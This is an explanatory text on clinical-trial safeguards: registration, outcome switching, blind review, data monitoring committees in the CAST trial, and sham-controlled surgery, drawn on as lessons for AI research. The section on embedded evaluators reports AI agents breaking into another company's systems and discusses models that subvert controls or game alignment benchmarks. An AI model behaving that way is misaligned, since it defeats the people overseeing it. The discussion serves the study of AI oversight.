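A trial with blinded assessors can still mislead, because the researchers choose which results to report. The eczema researchers, for instance, could report results from week eight instead of week twelve without readers knowing.

Researchers who choose which outcome to report after seeing the results can find an apparent benefit by chance. At the usual significance level, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of appearing to improve any one outcome. If a trial measures twelve unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one apparent improvement is about 26%.

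A trial registry entry and a statistical analysis plan both limit this freedom. The registry entry is a public, dated record of what the researchers intend to measure. The analysis plan is much more detailed.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) pays for large trials of treatments for heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 of its trials of drugs and supplements, each of which cost more than $500,000 a year:

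| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

Registration could explain the drop. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If their investigators had been free to make that measure the main outcome, they could have claimed success almost as often as the earlier investigators did. This shows that researchers had the opportunity to switch outcomes, but not that the earlier ones did so. In 23 of the 30 earlier papers, the investigators named a main outcome, but readers can't tell when they chose it.

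The dates fit less well than the table suggests. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Registering late could still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced how they designed the trials.

The trials' main outcomes also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had a surrogate as their main outcome, such as blood pressure or the thickness of an artery wall, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing heart attacks, but this shift can't fully explain the drop in positive results, because the drop is just as steep among trials that counted deaths or illness, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

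Five of the later trials, a fifth of the group, tested the same idea, hormone treatment in women, and none found a benefit. Ordinary care for heart disease also improved, so new treatments had less to add. The NHLBI was directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that better-run trials explain the drop, because more precise measurement should make real benefits easier to find. Greater precision does reduce random error, but better methods also remove bias, which would make some apparent benefits disappear.

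They had more success ruling out placebo use and industry funding as explanations. The later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to use a placebo, and 23 of the 25 had some industry support, which would be expected to produce more positive results rather than fewer.

Deaths provide a partial check, as they did for blinding. They fell significantly in 5 of the 30 earlier trials but in at most 1 of the 25 later ones. Chance could explain the difference, but if it doesn't, something besides registration probably contributed, since researchers can't redefine death to get a better result.

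Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. It probably contributed, but a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials can't show how much.

### How registration became compulsory

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, mainly to help people with serious diseases find trials to join. Medical journals then gave researchers a stronger reason to register their trials. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not publish any trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 unless the researchers had registered it by the day the first participant joined.

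In 2007 Congress legally required registration of most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, except the earliest, small-scale ones. Researchers must enter the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, and main and secondary outcomes. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, they have until 21 days after the first patient enrols, which is looser than the editors' rule. They must post summary results within a year of collecting the final data on the main outcome, though they can apply for more time.

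The law applies to fewer than 15% of the studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov that started between 2017 and 2023, according to an internal FDA estimate reported in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). The rest include observational studies and trials of behavioural interventions.

Where the law does apply, it seems to have helped. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the law. Of 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 10 went unpublished and another 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. Researchers published all 6 such trials under the law, one with a misleading interpretation. But six trials is a very small sample, and a company seeking drug approval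 has unusually strong reasons to obey the FDA.

Many others don't obey. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can fine them over $14,000 per study per day (*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*). By that April, though, it had sent only 232 preliminary notices in 13 years (Fierce Biotech, *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*) and had never collected a fine (TechTarget, *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*). The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices had eight names on it in July 2026, and the agency sent two more notices that October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo (2026), *FDA issues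 noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Califf and his co-authors say that researchers who receive a notice usually comply, and if so, the FDA could get many more results by sending more notices.

Journals don't enforce their own rule very well either. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 improperly registered trials submitted to that journal. Most had been registered late, typically by about six months. Of the 176 trials, 155 were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only about one in six of the published papers disclosed the problem. *The BMJ* had also asked researchers whether they had registered their trial before enrolling anyone. Of the 72 late registrants who answered, 60 said yes.

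### Outcomes that disappear

Registration only prevents outcome switching if someone compares the paper with the registry. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took each trial's outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from the registry entry if there wasn't one, and searched the paper for each outcome. They accepted any change the trial's researchers had declared, because there are often good reasons to change an outcome.

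| | Main outcomes | Secondary outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 97 | 818 |
| Reported as planned | 74 (76%) | 450 (55%) |
| Not reported at all | 19 | 367 |

The researchers had also added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new. Only 9 of the 67 trials had no discrepancy that needed correcting.

Goldacre and his co-authors wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

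The editors' objection had some merit, because COMPare counted undeclared changes without assessing whether they made the treatment look better. Some of the missing secondary outcomes may have been held back for a later paper. But readers can't tell a harmless omission from a convenient one unless the researchers declare it. An earlier review that Goldacre and his colleagues cite found eight studies of the effects of outcome switching, and in about half of the trials the switching favoured statistically significant results.

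COMPare's researchers asked others only to disclose changes to their outcomes, and they disclosed in their own paper that they had added two outcomes after starting.

### Settling the analysis before breaking the code

A registered outcome such as "severity of eczema at twelve weeks" still leaves a statistician to choose how to handle a patient who moved away in week six, or one who turned out to have psoriasis instead. The statistical analysis plan should cover such cases. It should also specify how often a data monitoring committee may look at the results early.

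Nobody can foresee every problem, so the team has to make some decisions after the data have come in. The standard guidance on how to do this is ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), known as E9. ICH is the body through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Its solution is a blind review, in which the team inspects the data before anyone learns which group is which. A typical trial ends like this:

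1. With the group labels hidden, the team decides whom to exclude and how to handle missing values. It also sorts departures from the protocol into major and minor ones, as EFSPI (2024), a federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, advises.
2. Data managers lock the database so that nobody can alter a value.
3. The statistician adds the team's decisions to the analysis plan and signs it.
4. Someone breaks the code and the team learns who received what.

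Some teams sign the plan before they lock the database, which does no harm as long as they do both before breaking the code.

Suppose the eczema tablet does nothing and 30 of 100 patients do badly in each group. A statistician who can see the labels excludes six patients on the drug who missed doses and did badly, but finds reasons to keep similar patients on placebo. The drug group now has 24 of 94 patients doing badly, or about 26%, so the drug seems to spare four or five patients in every hundred. With the labels hidden, she could still exclude patients who did badly, but she couldn't choose them by group.

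Side effects can still reveal which group is which, so the team should not look at side-effect data until it has made its decisions. An open-label trial can use the same procedure, with a statistician who works from coded data, although colleagues who treated the patients may already know how the groups compare.

E9 still applies, and ICH added to it with the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). An estimand is an exact description of the effect a trial sets out to measure. If the woman in the eczema trial buys a steroid cream in week five, the researchers could use her week-twelve result anyway, count her as a treatment failure, or estimate how she would have done without the cream. Each option answers a different question, and the drug may look better under one than another, so the researchers need to choose before they see the results.

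According to *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), by the industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate, researchers following ICH's newer guideline on running trials, E6(R3), should include the potential for unblinding in a blinded trial's risk assessment. The groups also recommend separating staff who know the treatment assignments from those who don't, recording every accidental unblinding, and reviewing the database before unblinding.

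An alignment researcher can follow the same steps. Some answers in the flattery test will be empty or cut off, and others will be refusals. She should decide how to count them, freeze the grades and write down the planned analysis before asking her colleague for the key. She should be careful about discarding refusals even with the labels hidden, because her method may have taught the new model to refuse whenever it would otherwise have flattered. Counting refusals as a separate category would reveal this.

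### Preregistering experiments with AI agents

Researchers increasingly use language models as participants in behavioural experiments, giving them economic games or moral dilemmas. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should register these experiments in advance, as many psychologists now do with theirs. Trying another version of an experiment on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas doing so with people means recruiting and paying more participants.

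Vaccaro lists 31 ways researchers can adjust an experiment until it gives the result they want. They can change the model or its version, the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers, or how much text the model may produce before it answers. After running the experiment, they can drop awkward scenarios, retry failed answers, change how they count refusals, or report the best of several scores. Few of these choices are visible in the published paper.

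To show how much such choices matter, she tested whether models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, making 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each version she calculated an anchoring index, where 0 means the anchor had no effect and 0.5 means, roughly, that raising the anchor by 100 raises the estimate by 50. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below 0, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

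A researcher could therefore pick three models from different companies and report "consistent evidence" of human-like anchoring, or pick others and report none. But the range doesn't measure how much bias there is in published work. Some models may really be more prone to anchoring, and some questions may invite it more, so many of the 2,430 results could be correct answers to slightly different research questions. Only the rule for outliers is purely a matter of analysis. Vaccaro calls the simulation an illustration, and it shows how little a reader learns from one version without knowing how many others the researcher tried.

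Her template for registering an experiment asks for the exact version of the model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the main outcome and the statistical test. In the flattery experiment, the researcher would also register her rule for refusals and the LLM judge's version and instructions. If she planned to test three models to show that her method works generally, she would have to name all three and report the results for each.

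The template lets researchers change their plan if they write the rule for the change beforehand. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they switch to harder questions from a reserve set if a model gets more than 90% of the pilot questions right. Researchers can still explore freely, as long as they label the results as exploratory.

### Running first and registering later

Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. A researcher can privately run fifty versions, register the one that worked, and run it again. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, and she asks researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot runs, which models they tested, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis.

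The harm from private runs depends on what the researcher uses them to choose. Suppose her method for reducing flattery does nothing, and she tries it on fifteen sets of prompts. The chance that at least one set shows a significant drop in flattery is about 32%. If she registers that set and runs it again, she will probably get much the same result, because the two models still happen to differ on those prompts. A new set of similar prompts would probably reveal the error, since a method that does nothing would show a significant drop there only about one time in forty.

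New prompts won't help if the choice makes a difference. Perhaps her method works only when users ask for "honest feedback", and she found this out after fourteen other wordings failed. New prompts containing that phrase will confirm her result, which is true but much narrower than it looks. Readers need to know about the fourteen failures, and they can learn about them only if she discloses her pilot runs.

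Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. The risk is small if nobody else saw the pilot runs. Patients and hospitals have evidence of when a clinical trial began, yet most of the late registrants who answered *The BMJ* claimed to have registered on time. A company testing its own model on its own computers may have the only logs of what it ran.

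A better safeguard is to withhold something the researcher needs until she registers. For example, a colleague could write the final prompts and release them only after seeing the dated registration. The researcher then couldn't choose a version that happens to work on those prompts. She could still have tried many versions on other prompts, so she should also disclose her pilot runs.

Vaccaro recommends OSF Registries, a general registry with more than 100,000 entries, and wants conferences to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Someone would still have to compare each paper with its registration, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial.

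## Data monitoring committees and the CAST trial

A locked analysis plan works best if nobody sees the results by treatment group until the trial is over, but somebody has to check them sooner in case the drug is killing people.

The investigators should not be the ones to see interim results. A doctor who learns that the new drug is doing better than the placebo may stop enrolling her sickest patients, because half of them would get the placebo, and one who learns that it is doing worse may quietly take his patients off it. Early differences often disappear as more results come in, so either doctor could spoil the trial by reacting to a chance difference.

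Large trials therefore often give the job to a data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees the interim results by treatment group while the investigators don't. It usually includes doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician. The protocol of a 2026 heart trial, *Convergent Hybrid Ablation Versus Catheter Ablation in Patients With Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, calls for at least three senior experts with no ties to the trial or the organisation responsible for it. They will meet once a year, or sooner if a safety problem appears, to review adverse events and the completeness of follow-up.

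A committee can advise the sponsor to continue the trial, change it or stop it. The sponsor decides, ideally without seeing the numbers behind the advice.

### Why early looks need stricter thresholds

Suppose a drug does nothing and the committee tests for a difference at the usual 5% level. A single test at the end has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the committee tests five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. Five independent tests would give about 23%, but each test includes the patients from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree.

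The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used set of boundaries in 1979. For five looks, the difference between the groups must exceed 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors at look k. A standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next.

| Look | Share of data collected | Standard errors needed | p-value needed |
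|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug does nothing. Only an overwhelming result can stop the trial at the first look, but the last test requires a difference barely larger than the 1.96 standard errors that a single test would need. The overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%.

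An alignment researcher has the same problem if she checks her flattery results after every hundred prompts and stops when they become significant. She can usually avoid it by fixing the number of prompts in advance and looking once, since nobody is harmed while she waits. Researchers testing a drug that might be killing patients can't wait until the end of the trial to look at the results.

### Drugs that were supposed to save lives

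In the 1980s, doctors knew that frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a roughly fourfold higher death rate. A plausible reason was that the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Two approved drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well, and many doctors assumed they would also prevent deaths.

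The NHLBI, the US heart institute, sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. CAST compared encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, with placebos in people who had survived a heart attack and had few or no symptoms from their extra beats. Patients first tried the drugs without blinding. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were randomised, so CAST tested the drugs in people for whom they seemed to work.

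*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes the monitoring board's work. The board first met in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. The investigators had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, at the 5% level. The board tightened this to 2.5% and added a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory because it didn't want to be bound by a formula. The thresholds came from a method that DeMets had devised with Gordon Lan, which calculates them from the share of expected deaths that have occurred. This meant the board didn't have to fix the number and timing of its meetings in advance.

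The board also decided to look at the results under coded labels to stay objective, though it could ask for the code at any time. When it saw its first results in September 1988, 3 of 576 patients on Drug X had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 on Drug Y.

If the treatments were equally safe, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand trials. But these 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number the board expected by the end of the trial. The board made no recommendation, left the labels hidden and planned to meet again in six months.

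The patients on Drug Y were taking the real drugs. Had they been the placebo group, the drugs would have been saving lives, and waiting for firmer proof would have made sense. A committee should need less evidence to stop a harmful treatment than to declare a new one a success, and the board couldn't apply that distinction without knowing which group had received the drugs. Blinding an assessor removes a reason to judge the groups differently, but a monitoring committee has good reasons to judge them differently, so coding the labels for the board seems to have been a mistake.

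They may not have changed the outcome, though. Many deaths had not yet reached the database. DeMets and Friedman report that a search of the clinics at that point would have changed the death count from 3 against 19 to 10 against 22. The revised split would happen by chance about one time in twenty, and it would not have crossed the boundary for harm. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the deaths reported later would have removed much of the evidence for its decision.

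The trial's coordinating centre kept its own monthly count, and in January 1989 it warned the NHLBI that the gap was growing. The NHLBI saw the unblinded figures in February, and the board saw them on 2 March. The board asked the centre to check that nobody had mixed up the treatment codes and to search the clinics for unreported deaths.

The earlier figures still held when the board met in April. By then, 33 patients on encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 on the matching placebos. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 on the drugs and 22 on the placebos. The board recommended stopping both drugs, although only 15% of the expected deaths had been reported. It told the NHLBI the same day and the investigators the next. The public heard soon afterwards, because doctors were prescribing the drugs to many people outside the trial.

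The final report counted 63 events among the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Journal Watch describes all of these as deaths, but the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce includes eight patients who were resuscitated after their hearts stopped, seven of them on the drugs. The rate was higher on the drugs with or without those eight patients.

A second trial continued to test moricizine and also gave some patients a placebo during the initial two-week period. The first trial had no placebo group in that period, so nobody could tell whether deaths during it were due to the drugs. This time 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo, and the board stopped that trial too.

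### When the proxy improves and the patient dies

Extra heartbeats were a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker or easier to obtain. A pilot study had shown that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and had found no sign of major toxicity. Only a large trial that counted deaths could show that the drugs were killing people. A single doctor was unlikely to notice, because some people die suddenly after a heart attack with or without the drugs.

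The fourfold difference in death rates came from observing patients without changing their heartbeats. Extra beats may partly be a sign of a badly damaged heart, and suppressing them would not repair that damage. A drug can also affect survival in ways that the surrogate doesn't measure. Arrhythmias accounted for 43 of the 63 deaths and cardiac arrests on encainide and flecainide, compared with 16 of the 26 on placebo, so drugs that suppressed mild arrhythmias evidently caused fatal ones.

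A surrogate is trustworthy only if the treatment affects the real outcome mainly through the surrogate. To establish this, researchers need trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome, because a correlation between them isn't enough. Even then, a new kind of drug may act differently from the ones they tested.

People can also overlook the outcome that matters even when they have measured it. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of another drug of this type, lorcainide. By the sixth week, 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Of those still available for heart monitoring, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic and said they hadn't designed the trial to study survival. The comparison of arrhythmias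 was unfair because it left out the patients who had died.

Benchmarks can be surrogates for alignment in much the same way, which a later section takes up.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers also have people with a stake in the result watching for signs of harm. The closest counterpart to a monitoring committee is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company and reports on its safety. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because it arose much earlier in development.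 CAST's board likewise needed to be in place before the first patient enrolled.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can redact narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. Other evaluators work under tighter restrictions. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

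OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares to contract work.

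Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, and the terms support him. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

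| | CAST's board | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All results, with labels on request | Much like an employee's, with some exclusions | Selected models, records and staff |
| Limits on publishing | Final counts published in full | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute | Redactions, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say or Apollo must verify it |
| Who decides whether to stop | NHLBI | Anthropic | OpenAI |

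METR had already been studying Anthropic under an earlier arrangement. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including some critical of Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

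ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration could help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable worry, and monitoring committees also keep their numbers secret, but only while the trial is running. The number of deaths in CAST is now public, whereas the evidence behind METR's conclusions may never be released.

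The evaluators' independence is also open to question. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of the companies' models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has closer ties. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Medicine has this problem too, since sponsors usually choose and pay their own monitoring committees. The usual safeguard is to bar people with other financial interests in the result, which would probably exclude Accenture.

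Gyges also complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders. A data monitoring committee is a fairer comparison because it, too, can only advise. Its advice is hard to ignore because the trial is still running and the sponsor agreed beforehand on what would count as a reason to stop.

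In its second November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this opinion almost four months later, and nobody had decided in advance what should happen if METR and Anthropic disagreed.

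A developer could settle that before a training run starts. For instance, it might agree to pause the run if outside evaluators confirm more than five attempts by the model to get around its controls in 10,000 monitored tasks, and to resume only once the evaluators are satisfied with the explanation. As in a trial, the threshold would have to account for how often the evaluators check.

Deciding what to count is the hard part. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on alignment benchmarks. If so, a model could stay below the threshold while becoming more dangerous, much as the treated patients in CAST had steadier heartbeats but died more often. Evaluators who can inspect the training run have some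 chance of noticing this, so there is good reason to give them wide access even before anyone agrees on a threshold.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual outside audits of AI developers from 2028. An audit that a company can't cancel would fix one weakness of the present arrangements, but a year is a long time between audits. CAST's board stopped two drugs seven months after its first results, and DeMets and Friedman thought even that had left little time for deliberation.

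## Sham surgery and inert baselines in alignment experiments

The placebos in CAST were tablets, which are easy to imitate. Operations are harder to imitate, and for a long time surgeons and cardiologists relied on trials in which patients knew whether they had been operated on. The alternative is a sham procedure, which imitates the operation but leaves out the part believed to work.

Percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI) went for decades without a sham-controlled trial. A cardiologist passes a thin tube through an artery in the wrist or groin up to the heart and props open a narrowed artery with a mesh tube called a stent. Many people have PCI for stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on with exertion. Nowbar, Francis and Al-Lamee (2021), in *Quality of Life Assessment in Trials of Revascularization for Chronic Stable Angina*, explain that PCI doesn't reduce heart attacks or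 deaths in these patients but does seem to relieve their symptoms. The case for PCI therefore depended on how patients said they felt in trials where they knew which treatment they had received.

ORBITA, reported in 2017, was the first trial to compare PCI for stable angina with a sham. It randomised 200 patients at five British sites, each with one badly narrowed artery, after doctors had spent six weeks adjusting their angina drugs. In both groups, the cardiologist threaded a tube into the heart and measured the pressure across the narrowing. A computer then assigned the patient to receive a stent or not. Patients wore headphones playing music throughout so that they couldn't overhear the staff (American College of Cardiology, *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty*, 2017). Those in the sham group stayed sedated on the table for at least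 15 minutes before the cardiologist withdrew the tube.

In the trial reported in *Dobutamine Stress Echocardiography Ischemia as a Predictor of the Placebo-Controlled Efficacy*, the people in the room had to know who got a stent, but the patients and the medical team outside the room didn't know. In a related pilot trial, the staff also have to hide the time, because patients could guess their treatment from how long the procedure took. *The challenges of a randomised placebo-controlled trial of CTO PCI vs. placebo* describes how staff remove every clock and watch from the ward and corridors, have patients put away their phones, and stagger the start times so that the night staff can't work out the treatment either.

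After six weeks, ORBITA's stent patients could exercise on a treadmill for 28.4 seconds longer than before, and its sham patients for 11.8 seconds longer. The difference was 16.6 seconds, with a confidence interval from −8.9 to 42.0, so it was not statistically significant. An unblinded trial in 1992 had reported a 96-second benefit from an older version of the procedure that did not use stents.

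*Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* reports that four patients in the sham group had complications from the pressure-measuring wire and then needed a real PCI. Nowbar and her co-authors, two of whom helped run the ORBITA trial, answer that critics of sham surgery rarely mention the opposite danger, that an ineffective operation becomes routine and harms many more people who never volunteered.

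### What ORBITA did and didn't show

Gelman, Carlin and Nallamothu (2019), in *ORBITA and coronary stents*, object to newspaper reports that stents didn't work, because a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. The investigators had designed the trial to detect a gain of 30 seconds, which is well inside the confidence interval.

They also question how the trial adjusted for the patients' starting points. By chance, the stent group could exercise for 528 seconds at the start and the sham group for 490. People who do badly on one test tend to do somewhat better on the next because their performance varies from day to day. The sham group would probably have caught up a little anyway, and subtracting each group's starting time counts that as a real improvement. A standard correction raises the estimated benefit of stents to 21 seconds and lowers the p-value from 0.20 to 0.09.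 Gelman and his co-authors chose this correction after seeing the results, and they praise the investigators for keeping to their registered analysis. But they argue that a reasonable team could have planned the corrected analysis and reported a more favorable result.

The trial was also small. Exercise times varied between patients more than twice as much as the investigators had assumed, and Byrne calculates in *Fallout from the ORBITA trial* that the trial's chance of detecting the planned effect may have been as low as 20%. He adds that six weeks is a short follow-up.

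These objections are good, but they leave room for only a small benefit. Even the top of the confidence interval, 42 seconds, is less than half the benefit the unblinded trial reported. Other results were mixed. Ultrasound scans showed that the stents clearly improved how the heart muscle worked under stress, but the planned measures of symptoms barely differed between the groups. About half of the stent patients became free of angina, compared with under a third of the sham patients, but the investigators hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

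A more interesting objection was that ORBITA's patients were taking about three angina drugs each, which left a stent little pain to relieve. The same researchers therefore ran a second trial, ORBITA-2, in which patients first stopped their angina drugs. *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023) describes its stricter blinding. Staff randomised each of the 301 patients only after sedating them until they no longer responded to speech or touch. The cardiologist had no further contact with the patient, and both groups went home with the same paperwork and the same anti-clotting drugs.

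Patients recorded their angina every day on a phone. After twelve weeks, the stent group had 0.3 episodes a day and the sham group had 0.7. On a score that combined episodes, drug use and serious events such as heart attacks, the stent group averaged 2.9 and the sham group 5.6. If stents had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Stents added about 60 seconds of exercise time, roughly as much as a single angina drug, but 59% of the stent patients still had symptoms.

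Stents still helped when compared with a sham procedure, but the benefit was moderate and depended on what other drugs the patient was taking. The unblinded trials could not establish either point.

Renal denervation fared worse against a sham. In this procedure, a doctor uses a heated catheter to destroy nerves around the kidney arteries in order to lower blood pressure. It was already in use in more than 80 countries when *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension* (Bhatt, Kandzari et al., 2014) reported SYMPLICITY HTN-3, the first large trial with a sham. In earlier trials, blood pressure had fallen by 20 to 25 mm Hg, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Renal Denervation in Patients With Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2014). In SYMPLICITY HTN-3, it fell by 14.1 mm Hg after the procedure and by 11.7 after the sham, a difference small enough to be due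 to chance. The doctors may have destroyed too few of the nerves, which would explain the smaller fall in the treated group but not why the control group improved almost as much. The control group's blood pressure hadn't changed in the previous, unblinded trial, and *Renal Denervation after Symplicity HTN-3* argues that blinding is the only credible explanation for the difference.

### When patients can tell

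A sham blinds people only if they can't tell it from the real treatment. In 2024 the FDA considered whether to approve MDMA (ecstasy) for post-traumatic stress disorder. The applicant, Lykos Therapeutics, had run two main trials in which patients had talking therapy with either MDMA or an inert placebo. MDMA alters mood and perception for hours, so these trials are an extreme case of functional unblinding, in which patients can work out from a treatment's effects whether they received it.

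In the second trial, patients on MDMA improved by about 9 points more than those on placebo, on an 80-point scale. The interviewers who scored them didn't know who had taken what, but most of the patients guessed correctly, and the scores depended on what they told the interviewers. A patient who has waited years for a new treatment and realises within an hour that she has been given a placebo may well feel worse, which would make the drug look better. Nobody can say how many of the 9 points came from this. The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data didn't show the treatment to be effective, partly for this reason and partly because of other problems, such as poorly recorded side effects. That August the agency declined to approve the drug and asked for another trial.

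One remedy is an active placebo, a drug that causes similar sensations but doesn't treat the disease. It might not help here, because some therapists believe that the experience of taking MDMA makes the therapy work. If they are right, a placebo that reproduced the experience would also treat the disease.

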